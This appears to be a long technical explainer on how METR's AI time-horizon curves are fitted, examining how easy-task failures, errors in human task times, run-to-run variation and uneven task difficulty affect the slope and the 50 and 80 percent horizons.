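When both the 50 and 80 percent horizons are published, readers can calculate the 90 and 99 percent horizons without finding β. Raising the ratio of the 50 to the 80 percent horizon to the power 1.58 gives the ratio of the 50 to the 90 percent horizon, and raising it to the power 3.31 gives the ratio of the 50 to the 99 percent horizon. For example, a 50-to-80 ratio of 4 gives ratios of 9 and 99, while a ratio of 10 gives about 38 and about 2,000.

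Uncertainty in the slope affects the horizon more at higher success rates. Changing the slope from 1 to 0.6 changes the 80 percent horizon by a factor of 2.5, the 90 percent horizon by a factor of 4.3 and the 99 percent horizon by a factor of 21. For Opus 4.6, using the common slope instead of the model's own changes the 80 percent horizon by less than half. At 99 percent, the model's own slope gives a horizon of about 19 seconds, the length of a single-step task in METR's suite, while the common slope gives about two minutes. METR publishes no 99 percent horizons, partly because measuring them would take many more tasks.

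## Checking whether easy failures or noisy task times flattened the curve

A slope as shallow as Claude Opus 4.6's 0.59 may describe the agent, or it may come from a few tasks and how the fit treats them. Failures on very easy tasks affect the curve far more than failures on hard ones. Errors in human times misplace tasks on the horizontal axis, which also flattens the curve. Both problems tend to make 80 percent horizons too short, and for the strongest agents they can make the 50 percent horizon too long.

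### What one easy failure costs

The logistic curve approaches 100 percent quickly as tasks get shorter. For an agent with a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 1, the curve predicts 99.9 percent success on 43-second tasks. Suppose the agent attempts ten such tasks once each and fails one. The table compares how well predictions of 99.9 percent and 90 percent fit that result, using the log-likelihood from METR's fitting procedure.

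| Predicted success | Nine passes | One failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | −0.01 | −6.91 | −6.92 |
| 90% | −0.95 | −2.30 | −3.25 |

The totals differ by 3.67, so the result is 39 times more probable under the 90 percent prediction, because the one failure outweighs the nine successes. If the agent had passed all ten tasks, the result would have been only 2.8 times more probable under the 99.9 percent prediction.

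To avoid this penalty, the program has to flatten the curve. If the horizon stays at 12 hours, predicting a 90 percent chance of success on a 43-second task requires a slope of 0.32. The other tasks usually keep the slope from falling that far, but a slope of 0.67, which predicts a 99 percent chance, already removes 60 percent of the extra penalty.

METR averages the runs on each task, so one failure in six runs lowers the task's average a sixth as much as six failures would. Short tasks that an agent fails every time therefore flatten the curve the most, and are the ones to check first.

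For the invented agent with six tasks and 36 runs, the table gives the curve's new fit after one pass becomes a failure, either on the 16-minute task or on the one-minute task.

| Extra failure | Slope (β) | 50 percent horizon | 80 percent horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 32 min | 7.9 min |
| On the 16-minute task | 0.94 | 25 min | 5.7 min |
| On the one-minute task | 0.75 | 25 min | 3.9 min |

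Both failures lower the 50 percent horizon by about the same amount, but the failure on the one-minute task reduces the slope five times as much as the other does and halves the 80 percent horizon.

### Counting every short task as a success

Barry tested this on real data in his March 2026 note for METR. He took Opus 4.6's results, counted every task under 15 minutes as a success and refitted the curve. The 80 percent horizon nearly doubled, from an hour and ten minutes to over two hours. The 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The new horizons imply a slope of roughly 0.9 or a little more, up from 0.59.

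The 50 percent horizon fell even though the altered results are at least as good as the real ones on every task. The short-task failures had flattened the curve, and a flatter curve makes a strong agent's 50 percent horizon longer, as it did under METR's old penalty. Without those failures, the curve could fall more steeply and cross 50 percent at a shorter task length. Opus 4.6 was the only model whose 50 percent horizon dropped substantially, probably because its horizon was the closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks.

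The test shows how sensitive the curve is to short tasks, but it overstates the error in the slope. The original curve predicts only 91 percent success on a 15-minute task, so about one run in eleven should fail if the curve is right. Counting those runs as successes removes failures that belong in the data. Tasks under 15 minutes also aren't all easy for AI models. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so a five-minute task may be about as hard for a model as a half-hour one.

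The shortest tasks don't seem to have flattened the curve. Barry found that dropping METR's single-step tasks, which take people 30 seconds or less, changes horizons by less than 10 percent. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI performance on ordinary office tasks, also refitted METR's original data without the shortest tasks. The slope barely changed, from 1.08 to 0.99 per tenfold increase in human time, or from 0.47 to 0.43 as β. The failures that flatten Opus 4.6's curve are therefore more likely to be on tasks that take people one to 15 minutes.

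### Broken tasks and real failures

Whether to correct for a failure on an easy task depends on its cause. If the task is faulty, for example because its instructions leave out something necessary or its scoring program rejects correct answers, the failure isn't evidence about the agent, and the task should be removed. Suites do contain faulty tasks. When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, it added 73 tasks, but the total rose by only 58, so it must have dropped 15. According to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, METR removed tasks because they were flawed.

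An agent can also fail an easy task by misreading a plain instruction or submitting its answer in the wrong format. People who use the agent for real work will run into the same failures, so leaving them out would make the agent look better than it is. Barry mentions research on human reliability that suggests people fail between one in 200 and one in 100 trivial tasks, so a perfect record isn't a realistic standard either.

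The slope is still a poor measure of real slips. Suppose an agent fails one run in 20 regardless of task length, but its success rate otherwise falls steeply around its horizon. The logistic curve has no term for a constant failure rate, so the fit turns the slips into a gradual decline across the whole range. It then predicts too many failures on moderately short tasks and too many successes on very long ones. Reporting the agent's observed success rate on short tasks alongside the slope would tell readers more.

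Barry tried a curve that levels off at 99.5 percent instead of 100, which allows for one slip in 200. His results imply that this moved Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon only to about 11 hours 13 minutes and its 80 percent horizon to about 1 hour 17 minutes. Those changes are much smaller than in the 15-minute test, which suggests that the model fails short tasks too often for rare slips to explain the flat curve.

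The pattern of failures can help identify broken tasks, but it can also mislead. Opus 4.5 failed every run of two public HCAST tasks, "which does worse" and a symbolic regression task, where the agent has to find a formula that fits some data. Opus 4.6 also failed every run of "which does worse" but passed 83 percent of its runs on the regression task. The regression task was therefore solvable, and it would have been a mistake to drop it because Opus 4.5 always failed. "Which does worse" may be broken or just hard, and someone has to read the task and the runs to find out.

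Dropping all the tasks that no model solves is risky because, if those tasks are short, removing them steepens every curve whether or not the tasks were broken. Zhao simulated this kind of filtering for a related statistic, calculated from repeated runs, and found that it introduced a clear bias, while the unfiltered data gave almost none.

Failures can also cluster because of the tasks' subject matter. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post from late 2025, notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in about 60 percent of runs on tasks of one to two hours but in none on tasks of two to four hours. TH1.0 had only six tasks in the longer group, mostly cybersecurity contests. The post suggests that Anthropic may have been careful about training the model in skills that could help attackers. The failures on these longer tasks pull the fitted curve well below the model's actual success rate on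 tasks of half an hour to two hours.

### How errors in human times flatten the slope

Suppose an agent passes every task that truly takes a person less than an hour and fails every longer one. Its true success curve drops straight from 100% to zero at one hour. Now suppose a 40-minute task is mistakenly recorded as taking two hours, and a 90-minute task as taking 20 minutes. The agent then appears to pass a two-hour task and fail a 20-minute one. With enough such errors, the measured curve slopes gently instead of dropping sharply.

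Some of the easy failures in the previous test may come from errors in the recorded human times. If a task that really takes an hour is recorded as taking five minutes, an agent's failure on it looks like a failure on an easy task, where the curve is most sensitive. Counting short tasks as successes would remove that failure too, so the 15-minute test can't separate real failures on easy tasks from errors in human times.

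For a straight-line regression, statisticians have an exact formula for the flattening. If the errors are independent of the true times, the fitted slope is the true slope multiplied by

τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the logarithms of the true times, and σ is the standard deviation of the errors in those logarithms. The same errors flatten the curve more when the tasks are similar in length, because τ is smaller. A logistic curve flattens somewhat more than the formula implies, because tasks with the same recorded time have different true times, and averaging an S-shaped curve over those times makes it more gradual.

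Barry has estimated how large the errors in task times are. From the spread of times on tasks that several people had completed, he estimated that about 80 percent of single timings are within a factor of three of the true time. He also used tasks that had both a measured time and an expert's estimate made beforehand, and found that about 80 percent of the estimates are within a factor of four. Averaging several people's times reduces the error; with four successful attempts, 80 percent of the averages would be within a factor of about 1.7.

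The next table shows roughly how much errors of these sizes would flatten a true slope of 0.87 if every task had the same kind of time. Two thirds of the tasks are within a factor of 25 of the middle length in the wide suite, and within a factor of five in the narrow suite.

| Source of the human times | Wide suite | Narrow suite |
|---|---|---|
| One timing per task | 12% flatter | 24% flatter |
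| Expert estimates | 20% flatter | 36% flatter |

METR's full suite spans an even wider range of task times, but a slope fitted only to tasks longer than an hour is closer to the narrow case.

Errors of this size can't explain every shallow slope. Mertens and colleagues found a slope of only 0.27 per tenfold increase in human time, a quarter of the 1.08 they calculated from METR's data. In their simulations, flattening the steeper slope to the shallower one required a median error of a factor of 5.5. Barry's estimates imply median errors of factors of about 1.7 for single timings and 2 for expert estimates. The workers in the office-task study may have been less accurate, since they reported task times in a survey, but Mertens and colleagues consider a factor of 5.5 implausible.

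An error that affects all tasks equally moves the horizons but not the slope. ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that grows with task length does change the slope. For example, stronger engineers may have done the harder tasks, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are and the fitted slope too steep. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias.

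### Estimating the slope without the noise

Nobody can remove the errors from METR's human times, but it is easy to add more. Simulation-extrapolation, or SIMEX, adds noise in steps, measures how the result changes and then projects the change backwards to a point with no noise. Barry applied it to each model's horizons as follows:

1. He set the size of the existing errors. On a logarithmic scale, the standard deviation was 0.78 divided by the square root of the number of successful timings, or 1.05 for an expert's estimate. He treated the single-step tasks as free of error.
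2. He multiplied each human time by a random factor. The variance of the added noise was λ times the variance of the existing error, so λ = 1 doubles the total.
3. He created 200 such data sets for each value of λ and refitted the curve to each.
4. He fitted the relation between noise and horizon as exp(c × λ), where the result is the new horizon divided by the original one and c measures how fast the horizon changes.
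5. He set λ to −1, which stands for removing the existing noise. The corrected horizon is the original one multiplied by exp(−c).

For Opus 4.6, the correction lowers the 50 percent horizon by 36 percent. This implies that doubling the noise lengthened the horizon by about 56 percent on average. But when Barry added about as much noise as the data already contain, the middle 95 percent of results from individual data sets ranged from no change to a 150 percent increase.

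The table shows the corrected horizons. The slopes are calculated from each pair of horizons.

| Fit for Opus 4.6 | 50 percent horizon | 80 percent horizon | Slope (β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own slope, all tasks | 12 h → 7 h 38 min | 1 h 10 min → 1 h 16 min | 0.59 → 0.77 |
| Own slope, private tasks only | 7 h 11 min → 5 h 20 min | 51 min → 1 h 1 min | 0.65 → 0.84 |
| Common slope, all tasks | 8 h 20 min → 7 h 51 min | 1 h 36 min → 1 h 30 min | 0.84 → 0.84 |

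After the correction, Opus 4.6 no longer looks unusual. Its slope rises most of the way to the common slope, and on the private tasks it matches it. The exact match is probably luck, given how uncertain the method is, but errors in human times and a few public tasks could account for all of the difference between this model's slope and the other models'.

Barry found little change in 50 percent horizons for models before Opus 4.5, but 80 percent horizons rose fairly consistently. The strongest models' 50 percent horizons are too long because the longest recorded times are likely to be overestimates, since the largest measurements in noisy data tend to have positive errors. The 80 percent horizon is too short because failures on hard tasks whose recorded times are too low are counted as failures on easy tasks. Barry roughly estimates the error at 30 percent for the best models' 50 percent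 horizons (range 0 to 60 percent) and 20 percent for 80 percent horizons (range 0 to 50 percent).

He also tried a cruder correction, lowering every human time above eight hours to eight hours. Recent models' 50 percent horizons fell by 10 to 15 percent, and their 80 percent horizons changed less. Some 50 percent horizons remained above eight hours, so a few wildly overestimated tasks can't fully explain the long horizons. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) cites the guessed times for long tasks as one reason not to take Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon literally. The model's 95 percent interval is 5.3 to 66 hours, so all of these corrected estimates fall inside it except the one for private tasks, which is right at its lower end.

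### An objection to the correction

Zhao points out that simulation-extrapolation assumes classical error, in which the recorded time varies around the true time. If two people are timed on a task and both happen to be slow, the recorded time is too long. In Berkson error, the true time varies around the recorded one. An expert might put down four hours for any task that looks like half a day's work, though some take three hours and others take six. The recorded time is then right on average, and a long recorded time isn't especially likely to be an overestimate.

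Berkson error flattens the curve less because it does not shrink the slope by τ² / (τ² + σ²). The curve still averages over a mixture of true times, which would flatten a slope of 0.87 by about 12 percent if the errors were as large as those in the expert estimates.

The simulation always adds classical noise, so the horizon changes as the noise increases, whichever kind of error was originally present. If the original error was Berkson, the extrapolation subtracts too much. In Zhao's example, which uses error sizes equivalent to Barry's, the method over-corrects by 5.5 percent when the error is as large as in a single timing and by 9.9 percent when it is as large as in an expert estimate. Those percentages are for Zhao's own statistic, which compares the chance of passing once with the chance of passing twice, so they don't carry over directly to horizons or slopes.

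METR's data probably contain both kinds of error. The error in an average of a few timings is close to classical, while the error in a careful expert's estimate may be closer to Berkson. Most of the long tasks, which matter most for the 50 percent horizons of the strongest models, have estimated times. The 36 percent correction for Opus 4.6 may therefore be too large.

### A checklist for a shallow curve

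These checks need the results of individual runs and a note of how each human time was obtained.

1. Group the tasks by human time and compare the observed success rate in each group with the fitted curve. If a few easy failures have flattened the curve, the agent usually does worse than predicted on the shortest tasks and better than predicted on somewhat longer ones. Errors in human times affect the whole range, so the flattened curve may fit well.
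2. Count all tasks under five minutes as successes, refit, and repeat with limits of 15 and 30 minutes. Then do the same with artificial results generated from the original curve. Short-task failures are a likely cause only if the slope rises much more in the real data than in the artificial data.
3. Refit the same curve by minimising squared error instead of maximising likelihood. In the ten-task example, squared error is 1.00 for the 99.9 percent prediction and 0.90 for the 90 percent one, so a single easy failure has much less influence. A large rise in the slope suggests that a few confident predictions were holding it down.
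4. See how other agents did on the short tasks that this agent failed. A broken task or a wrong human time affects every agent, while slips tend to fall on different tasks for different agents. If no agent ever passes a task and no person has completed it, check the instructions and the scoring program. If only much stronger agents pass it, the human time may be too low.
5. Read the failed runs on short tasks. Drop a task only for a fault that would also stop a competent person, and drop it for every agent.
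6. Refit the curve using only tasks with measured human times. A steeper slope is consistent with errors in the estimates, but it doesn't prove them, because the two groups of tasks also differ in length and subject. Zhao's results on TH1.1 changed between the two groups, and Zhao could not tell which difference was responsible.
7. Add noise to the human times, in the amounts Barry estimated, and refit. If the slope hardly moves, errors in human times are probably not the main cause. If it falls clearly, they may be, but the corrected slope is only a rough guide because the kind of error is unknown.

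A slope that is still shallow after all this probably reflects uneven difficulty among tasks of the same length, erratic runs or both.

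## Separating erratic runs from uneven task difficulty

Suppose two agents each pass half of their runs on one-hour tasks. The first has a 50 percent chance of passing on every task, while the second always passes half of the tasks and always fails the rest. If their average success rates also match at every other task length, their fitted curves will be the same, but running each task more than once can distinguish them. If each agent attempts a randomly chosen one-hour task twice, the first has a 25 percent chance of passing both times and the second has a 50 percent chance, and this gap grows if they have to pass more runs in a row.

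| Runs of the same task | All pass, even-chance agent | All pass, all-or-nothing agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 50% |
| 4 | 6% | 50% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 50% |

Retrying works well with the even-chance agent if the user can recognise a good result, because four attempts include at least one success 94 percent of the time. Retrying is useless with the all-or-nothing agent, but a single trial shows whether that agent can do a recurring job.

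*Beyond pass@1* (2026), a paper on agent reliability, criticises METR's original study for not analysing how results vary between repeated runs. This criticism is fair when applied to the fitted curve, but METR published the results of its individual runs, so other researchers have been able to compare them.

### Estimating all-pass rates

The all-pass rate, written pass^k, is the probability that k runs of the same task all succeed. It comes from τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark of simulated customer-service work. It differs from pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds.

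To estimate the all-pass rate for two runs, take every possible pair of runs of a task and count the share of pairs in which both passed. Then average that share over tasks. For a task with y passes in n runs, the share is

y(y − 1) / (n(n − 1))

For larger k, the same idea gives C(y, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. Here is the calculation for four invented one-hour tasks with six runs each, so each task has 15 pairs of runs.

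| Task | Passes | Success rate | Pairs that both passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 of 6 | 100% | 15 of 15 |
| B | 4 of 6 | 67% | 6 of 15 |
| C | 2 of 6 | 33% | 1 of 15 |
| D | 0 of 6 | 0% | 0 of 15 |
| Average | | 50% | 37% |

The shortcut of squaring each task's observed success rate and averaging the squares makes agents look more consistent than they are. Here it would give 39 percent instead of 37. The shortcut's result is too high on average, by p(1 − p)/n for a task with true success rate p and n runs. For the even-chance agent with six runs per task, it would give 29 percent instead of 25.

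The estimate needs at least k runs of each task. Six runs are plenty for k = 2 but barely enough for k = 6, where each task can only score 0 or 1. Zhao also warns that if researchers rerun hard, long tasks more often than others, the tasks with enough runs for the estimate are no longer a fair sample.

An all-pass rate reflects capability as well as consistency, since an agent that fails every task is perfectly consistent but has a rate of zero. It is useful to compare the all-pass rate with a baseline, the rate the agent would have if all the tasks were equally hard for it. This baseline is the single-run success rate raised to the power k. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), Tran-Truong and Le show that the true all-pass rate can't be lower than the baseline if each task has its own fixed success rate. They recommend using the amount above the baseline as a simple sign that something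 varies from task to task.

For pairs, the excess equals the variance of the success rates across tasks. Dividing it by the largest value it could take gives the correlation between two runs of the same task:

(pass² − S²) / (S(1 − S))

S is the single-run success rate at the given task length. The correlation is 0 for the even-chance agent and 1 for the all-or-nothing agent. It is also the share of the variation in passes and fails that comes from differences between tasks. The rest comes from differences between runs of the same task. In the four-task example, the correlation is (0.367 − 0.25) / 0.25, or 0.47, so slightly more than half of the variation is between runs of the same task.

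The tasks have to be similar in length. If an agent always passes one-minute tasks and always fails ten-hour ones, a mixture of the two will show a high correlation between repeated runs of the same task, but the time humans take on each task already predicts that difference.

### What the repeated runs show

On its time-horizon page, METR describes GPT-5 as somewhere between the two extremes on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, around the model's 50 percent horizon. GPT-5 passed about a third of these tasks every time, failed about a third every time and had mixed results on the rest. An agent with a 50 percent chance of passing each task would get six identical results on only 3 percent of them.

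If GPT-5 has a 50 percent chance of passing each task with mixed results, two runs of a random task in this range both pass 42 percent of the time. The correlation between runs is then 0.67, so about two thirds of the variation comes from the tasks and one third from the runs. Six identical results don't prove that an outcome is certain, since GPT-5 would pass all six runs about half the time on a task with a 90 percent success rate. Allowing for this changes the correlation only slightly, to 0.70 if success rates follow a beta distribution that reproduces METR's thirds.

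Nguyen and Fithian looked for the same thing across all their models and tasks. They used the fitted success curves to calculate how often a model's runs on a task should all succeed or all fail if each run were an independent draw. The result was about 60 percent of the time, because many tasks are far too easy or far too hard for a given model. In the data, it happened 83 percent of the time.

This comparison accounts for human time, so the extra agreement between runs must come from something the curve leaves out. Uneven task difficulty is the obvious possible cause. Errors in human times would have the same effect, because a task with the wrong recorded time is harder or easier in every run than the curve predicts.

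Because runs of the same task agree so often, repeating a task adds little to the estimate of the curve. With a correlation of 0.67, six runs of one task carry about as much information about an agent's average success rate as 1.4 runs on separate tasks. Adding tasks is therefore the better way to get a more precise slope, although measuring consistency requires at least two runs of each task.

All-pass rates can also be turned into horizons. According to Zhao, Merlet Echavarría's October 2026 preprint *The reliability gap* did this by fitting a curve to the all-pass rate for four runs in METR's data. Averaged over the models, the task length, in human time, at which all four runs succeed 50 percent of the time was 2.33 times shorter than the ordinary 50 percent horizon on TH1.0 and 2.39 times shorter on TH1.1.

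An all-or-nothing agent, which always succeeds or always fails at a given task, would have the same 50 percent horizon for one run as for four runs that must all succeed. If instead all tasks of the same length were equally hard, four runs would all succeed half the time at the length where a single run succeeds 84 percent of the time. With the common slope of 0.84, that length is about seven times shorter than the single-run 50 percent horizon. The observed factor is 2.4, clearly above one but much smaller than seven. It is also smaller than the usual factor of about five between the 50 and 80 percent horizons, so an agent's horizon shrinks more if it has to succeed on 80 percent of random tasks than if it has to succeed four times running on the same task half the time.

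Zhao's own fits for two runs point the same way. For the ten strongest models on TH1.1, the median ratio of the single-success horizon to the two-success horizon is about 1.4. It would be 2.9 if tasks of the same length were equally hard. For all 20 models Zhao analysed on that suite, the median is about 1.6. Zhao does not conclude that stronger models are more consistent, because the difference between the two medians could also arise from where the suite's tasks fall on each model's curve.

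Runs might also agree because those launched together share a fault in the testing software, or because the model chooses almost the same words every time. Zhao grouped METR's runs by start time and found that pairs from the same batch did not agree more often than pairs from different batches. The estimated extra correlation was −0.04 on TH1.1 and 0.01 on TH1.0. But the test is weak. In simulations with a true extra correlation of 0.1, it detected the effect at most 13 percent of the time. It also can't detect a cause that affects every batch equally, such as a model that always makes the same choices.

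Other benchmarks show more of the erratic behaviour. *Beyond pass@1* reports that on τ-bench, OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded in 61 percent of single runs but passed all eight runs only 25 percent of the time. The second figure would have been 2 percent if every task had been equally hard, and 61 percent if the model had always passed or always failed each task. The comparison doesn't include how long the tasks take humans, so part of the difference between tasks may be due to their length.

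Researchers at Princeton keep a public tracker of agent reliability and find a substantial gap between pass@k and pass^k for every model they test. An all-or-nothing agent would have no gap, because if it succeeded on one run of a task, it would succeed on all of them. The tracker also shows that agents tend to choose similar kinds of actions from run to run but in a different order. According to the blog post that announced the underlying study, *New Paper*, the team ran each task five times with paraphrased instructions, on τ-bench and GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. Some of the disagreement between runs may therefore be a response to the wording, an effect that would not appear in METR's runs because they use identical instructions.

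The evidence from TH1.0 and TH1.1 fairly consistently shows that agents vary from run to run, but that most of the variation among tasks of the same length comes from the tasks. None of these analyses covers TH2, the suite that Kinniment and colleagues used, where the proportions could differ.

### How uneven difficulty flattens the curve

Uneven difficulty flattens the success curve in the same way that errors in human times do. We can think of each task as having an effective length for the agent, which may be longer or shorter than its human time. A one-hour task that involves reading a blurry screenshot might be as hard for the agent as an ordinary five-hour task. Another one-hour task might be as easy as an ordinary ten-minute one because the agent has memorized the relevant library.

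The single-task slope, b, is the rate at which the agent's log-odds of success fall as a task's effective length rises. If b is large, the agent passes nearly all runs of tasks slightly below its limit and fails nearly all runs of tasks slightly above it. If b is small, the result could go either way on many tasks, over a wide range of effective lengths. So b measures erratic performance, but the fitted curve does not give b, because the fit uses human time and averages over tasks whose effective lengths differ.

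Call σ the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of effective length among tasks with the same human time. If the spread is normal and equally wide at every length, the slope of the averaged curve is approximately

pooled slope ≈ b / √(1 + 0.346 b²σ²)

This approximation, by Zeger and colleagues, is standard in medical statistics. For example, *Multilevel logistic regression modelling to quantify variation in malaria prevalence in Ethiopia* uses it to convert effects within local clusters of households into effects for the whole population. It works because a logistic curve has almost the same shape as a cumulative normal curve, after multiplying the horizontal scale by 16√3/(15π), or 0.588. Averaging a cumulative normal curve over normally distributed shifts produces a flatter cumulative normal curve, and an exact formula gives the amount of flattening. The 0.346 is 0.588 squared.

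If b = 2 and σ = 2, the pooled slope is b/√(1 + 0.346b²σ²) = 2/2.56, or 0.78. On a single task, the agent's success rate drops from 80 to 50 percent when the effective length doubles. On the pooled curve, the same drop takes a 5.9-fold increase in length, which is the horizon gap. The agent therefore looks about three times as uneven as it is on any one task, solely because the tasks are mixed.

Even an agent that never varied between runs would have a shallow curve on these tasks. With σ = 2 and an infinitely steep b, the formula gives a pooled slope of 0.85 and a gap of about five. A gap of five is therefore compatible with perfect consistency, and it is close to the usual gap for real agents.

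The formula is easier to use backwards in this form:

1/(pooled slope)² ≈ 1/b² + 0.346σ²

Erratic runs contribute 1/b² to the flatness, and uneven tasks contribute 0.346σ². A pooled slope determines only the sum of the two. The table gives four combinations that all produce the common slope of 0.84, and shows the all-pass rate for two runs at the agent's 50 percent horizon. The spread is the factor by which effective length differs from human time at one standard deviation.

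| Single-task slope (b) | Spread in effective length | Pooled slope | Two runs both pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | none | 0.84 | 25% |
| 1.2 | 4.2 | 0.84 | 34% |
| 2 | 6.3 | 0.84 | 40% |
| 4 | 7.2 | 0.84 | 45% |

The pooled slope is the same in every row, but the all-pass rate rises from 25 to 45 percent, so repeated runs are enough to choose between the rows, at least roughly. If GPT-5's pooled slope is 0.84, its all-pass rate of 42 or 43 percent would fit a single-task slope of about 2.5. If its pooled slope is 1.11, as Zhao found on TH1.0, the single-task slope would be a little over 3.

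On these figures, GPT-5's success rate on a given task would fall from 80 to 50 percent if the task became as hard as one 1.5 to 1.8 times longer. METR's published 80 and 50 percent horizons for the model differ by a factor of 5.5, so most of that gap would come from differences between tasks. The calculation relies on METR's rough description in thirds, and it treats errors in the human completion times as differences in task difficulty.

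### A difficulty for every task

The pooled-slope formula treats the spread in task difficulty as a single number. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated a difficulty for each of METR's tasks, using a method from educational testing called item-response theory. An exam has the same problem as an AI benchmark, since the questions differ in difficulty, the students differ in ability, and the examiner sees only right and wrong answers. If nearly all students, including the best, get a question wrong, it is probably hard.

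In their model, the log-odds that agent j passes task i are

α_j − β × θ_i

Here α_j is the agent's ability and θ_i is the task's difficulty. The slope β is common to all agents, as in the common-slope fit, but it now applies to difficulty instead of human time. Difficulty itself has three parts:

θ_i = f(human time) + family effect + task effect

The function f is a flexible curve that can only rise. The family effect moves all the tasks in a family up or down together, so the model does not need METR's rule of thumb for weighting families. The task effect covers whatever is specific to one task. Both effects average zero, and their spread can change with human time.

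A single difficulty value per task isn't enough, because a task may suit one agent and not another of equal ability. The model therefore draws each agent's actual success rate on a task from a beta distribution centred on the predicted rate. The width of the distribution depends on a single correlation, which is the same for all agents. This lets repeated runs agree more often than ability and difficulty alone would predict, and keeps six unanimous runs from counting as six separate pieces of evidence.

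Nguyen and Fithian get a success curve by averaging the predicted success rate over all the difficulties that a new task might have, given how long it takes a human. The 50 and 80 percent horizons come from this averaged curve, so they describe random tasks of a given length.

The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes of human time is part of f. Average difficulty barely changes across that range, but individual tasks still differ a lot. Nguyen and Fithian point out that this could mean either that the difficulty of these tasks is hard to predict from anything, or that human time is the wrong predictor for them.

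Either way, a logistic curve can't fit the flat stretch. For an agent whose horizon lies between about 2 and 15 minutes, the fitted slope combines the flat region with the steeper ones on both sides, and it would be wrong to attribute the flatness to differences between runs. The effect also moves some of these agents' 50 percent horizons outside METR's original 95 percent intervals.

The model scored better than the common-slope curve on all 12 of the paper's measures when tested on data it had not been fitted to. Much of the improvement was for agents with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. But a simpler version, with the flexible curve and no separate task difficulties, also scored better than the common-slope curve on all 12. The scores are therefore good evidence for the flat stretch but weaker evidence for the rest of the model, whose support comes mostly from the 83 percent of sets that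 were unanimous.

The model uses the same slope and correlation for all agents, so it can show that agents in general are more consistent than the pooled curves suggest, but not that one agent is more consistent than another. Comparing agents' consistency would require a separate correlation for each agent.

METR's standard fit does not include a separate difficulty for each task. In his March note for METR, Barry lists adding these difficulties among the changes he had not been able to make. He did try a curve that assumes a correlation of 0.1 between runs of the same task. GPT-5's runs seem to agree much more than that, since METR's description of the model implies a correlation nearer 0.7.

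### Typical and marginal horizons

A public argument about the statistical consequences of uneven difficulty began in February 2026. In the LessWrong post *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss fitted another item-response model to METR's TH1.1 data and claimed that METR's 80 percent horizons were too long by roughly a factor of ten.

Moss's model also gives every task its own difficulty, with an average that depends on human time. The estimated spread was large. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as hard as a task 4.7 times longer. From this Moss derived two versions of the 80 percent horizon:

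- The typical horizon is the length at which an agent passes 80 percent of its runs on a task of average difficulty for that length.
- The marginal horizon is the length at which it passes 80 percent of its runs on tasks of that length chosen at random.

The two are equal at 50 percent, because the harder and easier tasks balance out. They don't balance out at 80 percent, because a task that is much easier than average can raise the success rate by at most 20 percentage points, while a much harder one can lower it by up to 80. The agent therefore needs shorter tasks to average 80 percent.

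If the agent with b = 2 and σ = 2 has a 50 percent horizon of eight hours, its typical 80 percent horizon is four hours, but its marginal one is about an hour and 20 minutes. Moss argued that the marginal horizon matters in practice, not the typical one, and nobody in the discussion disagreed. A user who hands over a random two-hour job can't assume it will be of average difficulty.

The dispute was over whether METR had been reporting typical or marginal horizons. Moss thought METR's figures were roughly typical horizons, because METR's curve treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR reported an 80 percent horizon of about 15 minutes, while Moss's model gave a typical horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal horizon of 0.8 minutes. If METR's figure was a typical horizon, the marginal horizon, which is the one users should care about, was under a minute.

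Thomas Kwa replied that METR's method is closer to the marginal version. When the program fits the curve near one hour, it uses every run of every task that takes humans about an hour, whether the task is hard or easy. Failures on unusually hard tasks have therefore already flattened the curve. Kwa added that METR couldn't have calculated a typical horizon because it never estimates the average difficulty of tasks of a given length.

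Barry made the same point more generally. To predict performance on a random task, a model that gives each task its own difficulty has to average over those difficulties. A model without task difficulties doesn't need that step, because the shape of its curve should already reflect the variation.

Medical statisticians make the same distinction when patients are grouped by hospital. *A note on obtaining correct marginal predictions from a random intercepts model* distinguishes conditional models, which include an effect for each group, from marginal models, which do not. Ordinary maximum likelihood can fit a marginal model while ignoring the groups. METR fits its curve this way, with tasks as the groups. The match isn't exact because the average of many logistic curves is not quite logistic, but the error is far smaller than a factor of ten.

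METR's figures already include the effect of uneven difficulty, so subtracting it would count it twice. For the invented agent, METR's procedure would find a pooled slope of about 0.78 and an 80 percent horizon close to the correct hour and 20 minutes. Treating 0.78 as the single-task slope and applying the spread again would give an elevenfold gap and a horizon of 43 minutes.

Moss accepted the main point and wrote that describing METR's approach as typical had been wrong. At first, Moss thought the approach might be "something else entirely" rather than marginal, because METR never explicitly averages over task difficulties. Barry replied that they agreed about the mathematics and that he meant only that METR's result is closer to marginal. The updated post still has the original claim in its title and summary.

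This settles what METR's curve estimates, but the estimates still differ widely. Kwa compared the figures for what was probably Claude Opus 4.5. Moss's typical horizon was around 110 minutes and the marginal horizon was 5 minutes, while METR's 80 percent horizon was 42 minutes. If METR's method is roughly marginal, the 42-minute and 5-minute figures estimate the same thing.

Kwa expected a good estimate of the marginal 80 percent horizon to be longer than METR's figure. Uneven difficulty and errors in human times both flatten METR's curve, but a marginal horizon should include only the effect of uneven difficulty. Removing the errors should make the curve steeper and the 80 percent horizon longer. Removing the effect of uneven difficulty as well would lengthen it further, to the typical horizon.

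Barry's own Bayesian model gave the same ordering. He calculated marginal horizons from METR's TH1.0 data, and for recent leading models his 80 percent horizons were about twice METR's. He thought part of the difference came from how he had selected the data, since his 50 percent horizons were often somewhat longer too. Most of his results were within METR's margins of error.

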